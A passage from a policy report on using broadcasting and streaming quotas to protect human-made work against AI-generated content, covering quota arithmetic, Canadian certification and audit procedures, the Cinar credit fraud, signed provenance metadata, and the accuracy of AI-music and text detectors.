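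Repetition is the other easy way to meet a quota, and France responded by limiting how much a station's ten most-played French-language songs can count towards it. Suppose 1,000 of a station's 2,500 song plays are in French, which just meets a 40% quota. If its ten most-played French songs account for 700 of those 1,000 plays, the 200 above half of the French total do not count, and its share falls to 800 out of 2,500, or 32%.

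The station can recover by replacing foreign songs with less familiar French ones. Each replacement adds one play outside the top ten and raises the ceiling on the top ten by half a play, so it adds one and a half plays to the quota count. The station therefore needs 134 replacements to get back to 40%, rather than 200. The rule rewards stations for widening their playlists without requiring them to drop their hits. The same formula would work for human-made songs if the regulator could already identify them. It would not limit how often a station repeated an AI-generated hit, just as the French cap did not limit foreign hits.

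### Catalogues that anyone can fill

A catalogue quota counts what a service offers, whether or not anyone plays it. The European Commission's 2020 guidelines treat a film, or one season of a series, as a single title. A service with a 32% European share, the EU average in 2025, could have subscribers who watch European films every week or never come across them.

AI makes this weakness much worse. In September 2025, the French music service Deezer reported that it was receiving over 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 28% of deliveries (Deezer, 2025). By April 2026 the number was about 75,000 a day, or 44% (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, 2026). Deezer then announced that AI tracks had exceeded half of deliveries at their peak in June (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). In October, the company's latest count was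 still nearly 90,000 a day, and over half of deliveries on peak days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

These tracks seem to be adding to other music rather than replacing it. The September 2025 figures imply about 77,000 other tracks a day and the April 2026 figures about 95,000, though some of those will be AI-assisted or will be AI tracks that Deezer's detector missed.

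Fully AI-generated tracks make up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads, at 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company also judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that uploaders had faked plays to collect royalties. If that still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks may make up less than half of one per cent of all streams. Deezer would miss a 60% quota for human-made music on its busiest upload days if the quota applied to uploads, but would easily meet it if it applied to listening.

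Suppose a video service has 100,000 titles, of which 35,000, or 35%, qualify under a 30% national quota. It then adds 40,000 AI-generated titles, which brings the catalogue to 140,000.

If the new titles do not qualify, the share falls to 35,000 out of 140,000, or 25%. The service now breaks the law even though it has removed no qualifying films. It could comply again by adding 10,000 qualifying titles or by deleting about 23,300 of the AI-generated ones, and deletion would almost certainly be cheaper.

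If the new titles do qualify, the share rises to 75,000 out of 140,000, or 54%. The service could then drop all 35,000 of its original qualifying titles and still have 40,000 out of 105,000, or 38%. If eligibility does not depend on how a work was made, a national quota could end up protecting no human work.

The base also changes when a service removes titles. In July 2026 Deezer said it would remove AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. If the quota were a share of the catalogue, this would raise the human share without changing what people hear. A regulator could avoid some of this effect by counting only titles with a minimum number of genuine plays, but it would then need reliable play counts, and Deezer found that 8% of all its streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

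### Making protected work easy to find

A prominence duty aims to make services show people the works they carry. Canada adopted a framework for this in May 2026, in the CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026). The framework treats Canadian and Indigenous works as discoverable if they are available and visible to audiences, including people who are not looking for them.

The framework has a sensible rule that services should not confine protected work to "Canada-specific silos", such as a single row of Canadian films far down the page. They should also include it in ordinary categories, playlists and recommendations, and make Canadian services at least as visible as comparable foreign ones. A row labelled "made by people" would be the same sort of silo, and could suggest that human work is a niche interest.

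But the CRTC set no targets. It found no widely accepted way to measure availability and visibility across platforms, and it considered standard requirements premature. Each service will instead make its own commitments, beginning with baseline measurements of what it shows and what people consume. Possible measures include how often the service displays Canadian titles, how often users click on them, and how long they watch. The CRTC expects its first general review after three years of measurement and reporting, whereas Deezer's upload figures went from 28% to half in nine months.

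Part of the delay is due to labelling. Several companies told the CRTC that they did not receive accurate data on which programmes had Canadian certificates, so they decided for themselves what to promote as Canadian. International systems for numbering films exist, but no trusted source links the numbers to certificates. A rule requiring human-made films would face a harder version of this problem, because nobody issues certificates for them.

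Deezer offers some evidence that visibility matters. It keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and credits this for the low share of listening that such tracks get. The size of the effect is uncertain because no comparable service does the opposite and publishes its numbers. Other services may differ. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought with them. That figure includes people with only one such track, and people who move their playlists may be unusually keen listeners. Still, 74% of the streaming users in the accompanying survey thought their playlists contained none.

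A legislator could copy Deezer's approach and bar services from recommending AI-generated work unless a user asks for it. The work would remain available, and services would not be responsible for what their users choose. This would be a heavier intervention than the Canadian one, because it demotes one kind of work instead of promoting another.

### How high to set the percentage

Britain is a useful guide because it changed its method of setting film quotas several times. The 1927 Act set a fixed schedule of rising percentages. The Moyne Committee proposed starting at 20% for distributors and 15% for cinemas, with annual reviews and a maximum of 50%. Under the 1948 Act, the Board of Trade set the figures by order after consulting an advisory council, and both Houses of Parliament had to approve them. An amending order could not affect a quota year that began less than six months later.

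The 1948 arrangement suits AI best. A percentage written into a statute in September 2025 would have been based on upload figures that were out of date by the following summer, while an order can change as the figures change and still give services time to adjust.

The usual reason for caution about a high percentage is that there may not be enough qualifying work to fill it. British cinemas complained that they could not find enough decent British films, and supply remains a serious worry in small countries. It is less of a worry for human-made music, which people still produce in huge quantities. But proof that music is human-made is scarce, and how much that matters depends on whether the law sets a minimum for human work or a maximum for AI-generated work.

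### Floors and caps

A 60% floor for human-made work and a 40% cap on AI-generated work would be the same rule if a regulator knew how every hour of programming was made and counted each hybrid as one or the other. In practice, the regulator will not be able to determine how some hours were made. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reports that Deezer's chief executive told Reuters that AI-assisted tracks remain harder to detect than fully generated ones.

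Suppose a broadcaster transmits 1,000 hours. Documents show that 500 were human-made, the regulator can show that 200 were AI-generated, and nobody can establish how the other 300 were made. The first row of the table gives the result. The other rows keep the same programmes but change what people can prove.

| Situation | Documented human | Shown to be AI | Undetermined | 60% floor | 40% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
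| Starting point | 500 | 200 | 300 | 50%, fails | 20%, passes |
| Producers document 150 more hours | 650 | 200 | 150 | 65%, passes | 20%, passes |
| Generated work becomes harder to identify | 500 | 50 | 450 | 50%, fails | 5%, passes |

The true human share at the starting point could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The floor counts all 300 undetermined hours as AI-generated, while the cap counts them as human-made. So a floor requires producers to prove that people made their content, and a cap leaves the regulator to prove that AI generated it.

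The choice between a cap on AI-made content and a floor for human-made content matters more as AI improves. Under a cap, a broadcaster has an incentive not to ask its suppliers how they work, and the rule becomes easier to satisfy as AI gets better at imitating human work. A floor gives the broadcaster a reason to ask for documents, because undocumented hours don't count toward it. The burden of proof then falls on the people who have the drafts, as it does under the Academy's rule on scripts.

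The drawback is that some human work will not count. A large studio's legal department can assemble the records, but a folk singer with a home studio may not be able to, so a broadcaster short of qualifying hours would prefer the studio's programmes. A legislator could reduce this problem by accepting a signed declaration for small productions and a release date as proof for old ones, though the release-date rule needs the age limit described above.

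Leaving undetermined hours out of the base gives a share of 500 out of 700, or 71%. This method has much of the same weakness as the cap, because a broadcaster would rather have a doubtful programme left undetermined than identified as machine-made.

Caps have a precedent in cinema. Koreans have argued for years about "screen monopoly", where one film takes up most of the country's screens. Parc and Messerlin (2022), in *Screen monopoly and diversity*, trace the complaint to *The Host*, which opened on 620 of 1,648 screens in 2006, or 38%. *Extreme Job* took 64.2% in its first week in 2019. Disney's *Frozen 2* opened later that year on 2,648 screens, which they give as 88% of the total, although their figures come to 86%. A Korean campaign group asked for an investigation of Disney, and the government began to consider tighter rules.

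Supporters of a cap pointed to France. Since a 1982 law, French cinema operators have negotiated commitments that include limits on how many of a multiplex's screens can show the same film. Parc and Messerlin argue against copying the French approach. They compared Korea and France from 2010 to 2019 and found that Korea released more films per head, 12.4 per million inhabitants a year against 10.5 in France in the years with comparable data, and that more Korean films than French films were hits at home.

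Their conclusion that Korea has more diversity depends heavily on adjusting for population. France released 2,838 films between 2016 and 2019 and Korea released 2,574, and a person choosing a film picks from what is on, whatever the country's population. Comparing two countries also doesn't establish what French cinemas would show without the commitments. Their evidence does support the weaker claim that a limit on screens per film does not guarantee variety.

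A limit of this kind is easy to enforce, because everyone knows which film is on which screen. A cap on AI-generated work is harder to enforce, because someone has to prove how each work was made. Legislators could avoid the problem of proof by adopting the Korean idea and limiting how much of a service any single title can occupy, regardless of whether people or machines made it. That limit would not affect most AI-generated music, however, because Deezer receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day and most of them have almost no listeners, whereas screen monopoly comes from one film on thousands of screens. Uploaders could get around a limit per uploader by opening more accounts.

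## Checking claims with records and audits

If the law requires a minimum amount of human-made work, producers have to prove their claims and someone has to check the evidence. Canada's procedure for checking nationality is a useful model. Officials there mostly compare documents that different people prepared for different purposes, and ask questions where the documents disagree. They seldom investigate a production directly.

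### One film through certification

A producer who wants a drama to count toward Canadian broadcasting quotas and also qualify for the federal film tax credit would apply to CAVCO, the tax-credit office. Only CAVCO's certificate brings the tax credit, and the CRTC accepts that certificate for quotas too. The CRTC's own certification is free and usually takes about 12 weeks, according to its *Canadian Program Certification Guide*, while CAVCO charges a fee and aims to decide within 180 days.

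CAVCO's *Application guidelines* (2020), which the office last updated in August 2025, and its current list of required documents, in CAVCO's *Canadian Film or Video Production Tax Credit*, describe a procedure that runs roughly like this:

1. The director, writer, lead actors and other key people each obtain a personnel number by sending CAVCO one document, such as a birth certificate or passport. The number is free, and a citizen's number never expires. A permanent resident's number expires with the residence card, and the resident should be ready to show the producer that he or she had valid status for the whole job.
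2. Before or during filming, the producer files a "Part A" application with the final budget, every financing agreement, the company's shareholders, and the names and pay of the key people. CAVCO does not accept redacted documents.
3. A junior officer checks that the file is complete, and a tax credit officer then examines it. Doubtful cases go to a compliance committee. A director general decides on the minister's behalf.
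4. After the film is finished, the producer files a "Part B" application with a copy of the film, its on-screen credits, a final cost report and a breakdown of Canadian and foreign spending. Because the film cost more than $500,000, an independent chartered accountant must audit the costs.
5. The Canada Revenue Agency works out the actual credit and can audit the company's books.

CAVCO identifies the lead actors by their screen time, pay and billing, then ranks them by pay. If a Canadian and a foreign lead earn the same, the foreign one ranks higher. A producer might try to make a foreign star look less important by paying part of the fee under a separate consulting contract. CAVCO's rules forbid this, and its officers can compare the actor's agreement with the budget, the credits and the film.

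The accountant's audit must disclose all foreign costs and every transaction with a related company, so it would probably reveal a payment to the producer's own firm. It confirms that the production paid a screenwriter, but it doesn't check who wrote the script.

CAVCO can recommend revoking a producer's certificate if the application contained an omission or a false statement. It first sends the producer its reasons and invites a reply, and the producer can ask the Federal Court to review the final decision. The law treats a revoked certificate as if it had never existed, so the Canada Revenue Agency takes back any credit it has already paid, according to its *Canadian Film or Video Production Tax Credit*.

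For the film in the example, the credit could be $240,000. It is 25% of qualifying labour costs, which are capped at 60% of the budget after subtracting public assistance, or $960,000. The producer also needs the Part B certificate. If filming began in March 2026 and the company's tax year ends in December, the certificate could come as late as December 2030 with the right extensions, and the producer has to keep usable records until then.

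CAVCO reviews a selection of applications in more depth each year. It also used to run a separate audit programme for Canadian content, but that has ended, according to a February 2023 entry in the change log for its guidelines. Most checking therefore happens while the application is open and the producer still needs the office's approval.

### From sworn affidavits to a signed form

Claims about what a person did on a production are closer to the problem of human authorship. Canada, for example, allows a foreign financier to have a "foreign courtesy credit", such as executive producer, if the person does not take control away from the Canadian producer. Under the CRTC's older rules, each foreigner with such a credit, except lead performers, had to swear an affidavit about his or her duties. The CRTC's *Appendix 4* includes a sample affidavit.

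In November 2025 the CRTC decided to replace the notarized affidavit with a standard attestation of duties form, as part of its new certification framework. The form will state that the foreigner's duties do not interfere with the Canadian producer's administrative, creative or financial decisions, and that the CRTC may audit the credit, ask for more documents and revoke the certification. Most participants in the review who commented on the proposal supported it.

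The CRTC probably lost little by dropping the notary requirement, because a notary confirms who signed a statement and that they swore to it, but not whether it is true. The conditions attached to the credit are the useful protection. Foreigners in these roles can spend no more than 25% of the main filming period on set, unless they are lead performers, and together they must earn less than the Canadian producers. Call sheets and payroll records can show whether a form is false on either point. Producers seeking the tax credit would still need a notary, because CAVCO's guidelines require affidavits.

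Telefilm Canada's *Declaration of the Production Company Regarding the Canadian Status of the Project* (2026) has wording that a human-made quota could borrow. A company officer declares that he or she has investigated the relevant facts, has personal knowledge of them, and understands that the funding body is relying on the statement. This makes it harder for the officer to blame an assistant for errors later.

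The phrase "personal knowledge" is a difficulty because a company officer can know who owns the film's copyright but usually cannot know whether a screenwriter working at home asked a model for the second act. A declaration about human authorship would have to come from the people who did the work, each vouching for their own part. The producer could then attest to having collected the declarations and having no reason to doubt them.

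The CRTC also lets people declare their own nationality. On the form in its *Appendix 3* (2017), they state that they are citizens or permanent residents, name the job they did, and agree to provide evidence on request. That promise is credible because a passport office or birth registry already holds the evidence, but a writer who promises similar evidence that a script is human-made has to supply it from his or her own computer.

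### What services report about themselves

Once producers have proved that works qualify, services report how many they show. In the EU, on-demand services give national regulators figures on their catalogues, and governments report to the European Commission every two years. A service could miscount, but its catalogue is open to subscribers, so a regulator or research body can recount the titles. Disagreements are more likely to be about which titles count as European.

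Radio is easier to check. Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986* require stations to keep recordings of their broadcasts for at least four weeks. On request, stations must also supply a list of the songs they played, in order, with the Canadian ones marked. The regulator can compare the list with the recording. Anyone with a receiver can also record the broadcasts, so a station that lists songs it didn't play risks being caught.

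Neither method establishes the origin of a work. For television, Canada links the two kinds of record with a certification number. The producer sends the certification letter to the broadcaster, which enters the number in its programme logs. A human-made quota could use the same system, with each work keeping one number across every service that carries it.

Under the CRTC's new framework, programmes that Canadian broadcasters or online services produce entirely in-house don't need formal certification, although they must still meet the criteria. A broadcaster would therefore judge for itself whether its own drama met the rule about humans in key creative positions, and file information only if the CRTC asked for it. In-house news and public affairs programmes qualify automatically, without having to meet the criteria. A human-made quota modelled on this system would have to remove the exemption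 for in-house programmes, because it would most benefit a broadcaster that wants to replace its own staff with AI.

### The Cinar affair

In the 1990s Cinar, a Montreal company known for children's series such as *Arthur*, put Canadians' names on scripts that Americans had written. The false credits helped its programmes qualify for Canadian tax credits and public funding. Checking the citizenship of the credited writers would not have exposed the fraud, because they were Canadian.

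The affair became public in October 1999, when a Bloc Québécois member raised the allegations in the House of Commons. The police opened an investigation. Cinar eventually paid C$17.8 million to the federal and Quebec tax authorities and C$2.6 million to Telefilm Canada. Quebec brought no criminal charges over the writing credits. In a separate scandal, Cinar disclosed in March 2000 that about US$122 million of its money had been invested without the board's approval, and its founders lost control of the company.

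Today's rules would make the same fraud harder. CAVCO normally awards the screenwriter's points only if everyone who worked on the script was Canadian, from the outline to the final dialogue polish. It makes an exception when a Canadian principal writer adapts a published Canadian work. CAVCO can ask for writers' agreements and for documents showing how the company acquired the story, though a company willing to invent a writer might also forge these.

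Schemes like Cinar's, which credit scripts to people who didn't write them, are usually fragile because several people know about them. The real writers expect payment, may want the credit, and can talk to a journalist or a union years later. The people who lend their names know too. If a model writes the script, the credited writer may be the only person who knows. There is no foreign writer to pay or to miss out on a credit, and the subscription used to produce the script may cost so little that it never appears in the production's accounts. Cinar's method would be cheaper now and much less likely to be exposed.

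### What records show about human authorship

Contracts and payroll records show that someone was hired and paid. They are hard to fake on a large scale because banks, tax offices, unions and the workers hold matching records. They also give a regulator a simple way to choose which productions to question. An animated feature with 200 artists on its payroll probably employed people to draw it, but a regulator should ask how one with only three was made.

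If one foreign party provides a significant share of a film's financing, Canada's certification office, CAVCO, expects the producer to show that this party does not control the production. A human-made quota could similarly expect producers who report very low labour costs to show that people made the work. The rule would need to allow for legitimate cases, since one person can spend five years animating a short film alone.

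Contracts can also set rules for how people use AI. The CRTC notes that collective agreements for Canadian performers and screenwriters already contain protections. A clause on AI use gives a writer or actor grounds to complain if a producer secretly substitutes AI, but it does less when a writer secretly uses AI and the producer is content not to know.

Drafts and version histories show the creative work more directly. A word processor can record when each paragraph appeared and how it changed. Thirty drafts over eight months, with abandoned scenes and an editor's comments in the margins, are good evidence that a person was at work. A screenplay pasted into the file all at once is suspicious, although some writers work on paper or in another program first.

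AI weakens drafts as evidence of human authorship because a model can write bad early drafts as easily as a good final one. It can add crossed-out scenes and plausible notes on why the author dropped them. Someone could also have software type the text in over several weeks to imitate gradual writing. Emails to an editor are better evidence, since the editor keeps copies and remembers the conversation. A dated copy deposited with a third party proves that a draft existed on a certain day, which helps against later fabrication, but a model could still have written it.

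A studio recording session leaves separate tracks for each instrument, failed takes, invoices, and witnesses such as the engineer and other musicians. The files alone are becoming weaker evidence of human work, because music generators can also export separate tracks. Witnesses are harder to fake, but a solo artist recording in a bedroom has no engineer or other musicians to confirm that the work is human-made, even when it is.

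### Signed metadata, step by step

One technical response is to make cameras and editing programs sign a record of what they did. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works as follows for a shot in a film:

1. The camera records the shot and writes a set of statements about it, for example that the file came from a camera at a certain time.
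2. It calculates a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing any part of the contents almost certainly changes the code.
3. It gathers the statements and the hash into a package called a manifest and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate attached to the signature identifies the signer, such as the camera's manufacturer.
4. An editor opens the shot in a program that supports the standard. The program lists the original as an "ingredient", records the changes, calculates a new hash and signs a new manifest. The earlier manifest can remain inside the new one.
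5. A regulator's software checks each signature, checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer, and recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the file since the last signature, the hash no longer matches.

An AI generator can use the same system to sign a statement that AI produced the file. The standard suits films better than songs or novels because a camera is present when a scene is shot, while no device is present when someone thinks of a melody.

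A valid signature proves that a particular signer made a statement and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statement is true. Someone can film an AI-generated picture on a screen with a genuine camera and get a valid signature. A fault can also make a camera sign an image it did not capture as an original. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer found such a fault in the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode. The company then revoked the certificates it had issued.

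Many websites and older programs also strip metadata when they convert a file, so an unsigned film could be human-made, AI-generated or just old. Under a minimum quota, unsigned works would not count unless the regulator accepted other evidence, and producers with old equipment would suffer first. It would be safer to treat a signature as one way to prove a claim, alongside contracts and witnesses.

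### Labels for human-authored books and music

Private certification schemes have faced the same problem and mostly rely on promises. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for its members' books. An author registers the title and signs an agreement stating that a person wrote the text. The scheme allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar. The public can look up registered books in a database. The Guild owns the mark and can act against people who misuse it, but does not examine each author's drafts before granting it. The scheme began as a membership benefit, covered by annual dues.

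The British scheme Books By People asks publishers about their editorial practices and checks a sample of their books more closely. This costs much less than examining every manuscript, and publishers have a reputation to protect. But a publisher that follows every procedure can still receive a novel whose author lied about how it was written.

The American radio company iHeartMedia adopted the slogan "Guaranteed Human" in November 2025. It promised not to use AI-generated presenters or play AI music with synthetic singers posing as people. It can check the promise about presenters against its own staff records, but for music it depends on what record companies and artists disclose, or on detection software.

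Voluntary schemes can tolerate some mistakes, since a wrongly labelled book mostly disappoints its reader. Under a quota, airtime and money depend on the label, so people have more reason to lie. Few people who join a voluntary scheme have a strong motive to cheat, so a low rate of known abuse would be weak evidence of what would happen under a law.

### The Korean audit of 2026

In Korea, where royalties depend on registration, the state Board of Audit and Inspection reported in March 2026 on songs filed with the copyright association KOMCA. According to Pyo, 29 composers had each submitted more than 200 songs in 2024, and about 5,200 of those songs showed signs of generative AI use.

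The 29 composers each filed more than 200 songs, or at least 5,829 in total, so the auditors suspected at most about 89% of their songs. A composer who writes 200 songs a year finishes one about every two days. Some professionals who write short cues for television may work that fast, so volume alone isn't proof. But the auditors used it to decide where to look, so they didn't have to examine every song in KOMCA's register.

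These composers had not necessarily lied. KOMCA introduced its declaration that a song contained no AI in March 2025, after the year that the auditors examined. The finding therefore shows how easily generated songs could be registered without a declaration, but not how many people would sign a false one. "Signs" of AI use are also not proof, and they might appear in the work of a composer who used AI only for an accompaniment.

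An audit by volume also works only until people learn the threshold. If the same 5,800 songs were spread across 290 names, each name would have 20 songs, which wouldn't stand out. This would require 261 more people willing to lend their names, so it would share some of the weakness of Cinar's scheme, although people could use relatives or invented identities. A regulator could make this harder by requiring a verified identity for each account and looking for accounts that share a bank account or address.

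### Which claims stay checkable

A person's nationality is a lasting fact that a government recorded before the film existed, for reasons unrelated to the film. A producer can check it before signing a contract, and an auditor can check it again four years later and get the same result.

Creative work often happens in private, and a regulator cannot observe it afterward. The best evidence of how a work was made usually comes from the person with the most to gain from it. A regulator could ask a songwriter to write another song in front of an official, but that would only test whether the songwriter can write songs. A good songwriter could still have used a model to write the original.

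| Claim | Best evidence | Who else can confirm it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer is Canadian | Passport or birth certificate | The government that issued it | Very little |
| A song came out before 2022 | Dated release | Shops, libraries, collecting societies | Very little |
| A band performed a concert | Recording of the event | Venue, crew and audience | Little, though the songs may be AI-written |
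| A film employed 60 named people | Payroll, tax records, audit | The workers, their union, the bank | Little, though they may have used AI |
| A singer recorded the lead vocal | Session files, studio invoice | Engineer; the singer can perform it again | Software can replace or transform a voice |
| A writer wrote the script | Drafts, version history, declaration | Sometimes an editor, often nobody | A model can generate the script and the drafts |

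The claims near the top can still be checked because someone outside the production has a record or memory of the fact. Legislators can test each criterion in a human-made quota by asking who else would know if the producer and the artist both lied. Everyone in the room would know whether a concert was performed live, but there may be no one else who knows whether a person wrote a lyric.

A quota based on the claims with the strongest evidence would favour live music, films with large crews and studio recordings made with other people. It would serve the aim of protecting incomes fairly well, because paying a crew is evidence of human work and also provides the income the law is meant to protect. It would do less for novelists, lyricists and people who record alone. Regulators could still ask them for signed declarations, as long as nobody treated these as proof.

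### What checking costs a small producer

The official fees for film certification are modest. CAVCO charges 0.15% of the eligible production cost for Part A, according to its *Fees*, and the same for Part B, according to its *Bulletin* on its 2024 rates. For the $2 million drama, which has an eligible production cost of $960,000, the two fees total $2,880, a little over 1% of the maximum tax credit. The accountant's audit and the staff time to assemble the file probably cost much more. CAVCO does not require an audit for productions under $500,000, and the CRTC does not require a cost breakdown from producers who had no foreign costs.

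Songs are harder to accommodate because each one earns little. Suppose a complete file, with drafts, session records and statements from everyone involved, takes ten hours to prepare. A musician who releases 20 songs a year would spend 200 hours on paperwork, or about five working weeks. A record company could hire someone to do this, but most independent musicians could not afford to.

A less time-consuming system would require a short declaration for every song and a full file only for a random sample. If the declaration takes 15 minutes and the regulator audits 2% of songs, the paperwork would take an average of 27 minutes a song, or nine hours a year for the same musician. The musician would still have to save drafts in case of an audit, but most software can do that automatically.

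Random audits work much better against mass filing than against occasional cheating. If the regulator audits 2% of songs, someone who declares 200 generated songs as human-made has about a 98% chance of having at least one selected, while someone who declares five has about a 10% chance. The regulator then has to establish that the selected song was generated. If the drafts look plausible and no one else was present when the song was made, the auditor may have nothing to examine except the song.

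## Checking finished works with detectors and watermarks

Two kinds of tool can help an auditor who has only the finished work. A detector is software that estimates whether AI generated a work by looking for traces that AI generators leave by accident. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator's maker deliberately adds to its output so that matching software can find it later. Unlike signed metadata, which accompanies a file, a watermark is part of the sound, picture or wording itself.

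### How a music detector works

Music offers the most detailed recent evidence, partly because Deezer has published a detection method. Many music generators first produce a compressed version of a song and then expand it into sound. The expansion leaves faint peaks at regularly spaced frequencies, which people usually cannot hear. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain that the positions of the peaks depend on the generator's design, not on the music it learned from. Deezer's published method finds them in four steps:

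1. It averages the track's frequencies over time, so that individual notes blur together and constant features remain.
2. It subtracts a smooth curve from the result, which leaves only sharp peaks.
3. It keeps the band from 5 to 16 kHz, where the peaks stand out best.
4. A simple statistical formula compares the peaks with those of known generators and produces a probability.

The formula has about 4,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 88 million in one of its larger rivals, so it takes little enough computing for a service to run it on every upload. Deezer's tool identified more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Wendel. Most other detectors are neural networks that learn from examples without anyone specifying what to look for.

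Deezer's method detects traces of the software used to produce a recording, which is not quite the same as detecting that no person wrote or performed the music. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, made AI versions of 150 existing songs by passing the original recordings through a neural codec, a program that compresses and rebuilds sound with the same kind of network layers as AI music generators. The detector flagged every one, although people had written and performed all the songs. That is the right result for a test of whether the software finds the traces, but a band's recording could be flagged for the same reason if it went through such a codec on its way to a radio station.

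### Unfamiliar music and edited files

Deezer estimates that its live system misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. To reduce errors further, it tags whole albums instead of single tracks (Deezer).

The published method did less well in a test by outside researchers. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) assembled 361,166 tracks, including the output of ten generators, and tested 11 detectors on short excerpts. In one of two harder tests, they trained each detector without examples from one generator and then tested it on that generator's output. In the other, they tested the detectors on 8,672 human tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. The table gives results for four of the detectors.

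| Detector | AI tracks missed, familiar generators | Human tracks flagged, familiar collection | Human tracks flagged, unfamiliar collection | AI tracks missed, hardest unfamiliar generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 97.3% |
| AST (neural network) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 7.4% |
| ResNet18+Spec (neural network) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.9% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 28.9% | 9.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

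ResNet18+Spec wrongly flagged nearly three quarters of the older human tracks, despite looking perfect in the first two columns. It had probably learned the sound of its training collection as well as the sound of AI music. Deezer's method produced the fewest false positives on unfamiliar music, but it missed nearly all the tracks from some generators absent from its training data. Yet it caught more than 98% of Suno tracks after training without them, so performance on one new generator is a poor guide to performance on another.

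Ircam, the French sound research institute, advertises 99% accuracy and less than 1% false positives for its detector. When Liu and colleagues tested it, it missed none of the tracks from Suno but 93% of those from Riffusion, an open-source generator. They suggest that it fell short of its advertised accuracy because commercial vendors train on tracks that don't match those from the ten generators in their study. The advertised figure may therefore be fair for the services Ircam's customers worry about most.

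The benchmark's Suno and Udio tracks came from an older dataset, and Suno has since released a new model. Liu and colleagues trained Deezer's method themselves, so their figures do not measure Deezer's live service. At the benchmark's 2% false-positive rate, Deezer would wrongly flag about 1,800 of the roughly 90,000 other tracks it receives on a busy day. Musicians would probably have complained loudly about that by now, which is some reason to think the live system does better.

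Ordinary editing also makes detection harder. Standard file compression made little difference to most of the stronger detectors, but after one common type of edit, Deezer's published method went from missing about 3% of AI tracks to missing 94%. Dugelay and colleagues, who include Deezer researchers, redesigned the method to withstand edits like this. On edited tracks from a recent Suno model, it scored 0.986 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.675 for the older method trained on the same material. The new version handles only one type of edit and only the generators in its training data. Retraining takes minutes on ordinary hardware, but someone first has to collect examples from each new generator.

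A human producer may edit a recording just as heavily, so *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) treats processed human music as something a detector must learn not to flag. A regulator buying a detector should also ask for it to be tested on such music.

### Text, images and video

Text has no sound wave or pixels in which a generator could leave a trace. Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since generated prose tends to contain likely words. Others are trained to distinguish human from generated text using large numbers of examples of both.

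The best commercial detectors of AI text now do well. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages of several genres and lengths. One of them, Pangram, almost never misclassified a passage, whether human or AI, even when the passage was very short or other software had reworded AI text to seem human. The paper also suggests a sensible way to choose a detector. The buyer first decides what share of human-written texts can be wrongly flagged, for instance one in 200, and then compares how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. But the study did not cover screenplays or song lyrics, and newer language models have appeared since.

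False accusations may also fall mainly on one group. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors flagged, on average, 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved a great deal since, but a country with several languages would still need to test them in each one.

For songs, software can transcribe the sung words and run a text detector on them. Editing the audio doesn't change the words, and *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) found the approach robust to such edits. It detects only AI-written lyrics, so it would not flag "Forest of the Heart", whose lyrics a person wrote.

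Image and video detectors look for unnatural patterns in fine detail, and some video detectors also check whether objects move consistently between frames. Many that did well on laboratory collections failed on material from the internet. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from fake and genuine media that circulated during 2024. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate fake from real, leading open-source detectors scored 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match trained forensic analysts. The test material was mostly the kind that spreads on social media, and studios' finished films might be easier or harder to judge.

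Films are also hard to check because they contain so many shots. Suppose a feature has 1,500 shots and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-made shots. It would flag about 15 shots in a film made without any AI, and almost every film would have some shots flagged. A regulator would have to set a minimum number of flagged shots before investigating, and a film with only a few generated shots would then go unnoticed.

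### What listeners can hear

Listeners cannot replace detection software. In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos, working for Deezer, asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide whether each was fully AI-generated. According to Wendel, 97% failed.

The figure is worse than chance. If failing meant getting at least one track wrong, people who tossed a coin for each track would have failed only 87.5% of the time. So the respondents were probably not guessing, and something about these three tracks misled most of them. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the only human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. People may have taken the polished modern recordings for human and found the old one odd. The survey is good evidence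 that AI-generated rock can pass as real, but three other songs could have produced a very different percentage. Either way, no regulator could rely on a panel of listeners to sort songs for a quota.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a regulator runs 100,000 works through a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated works and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the works are AI-generated.

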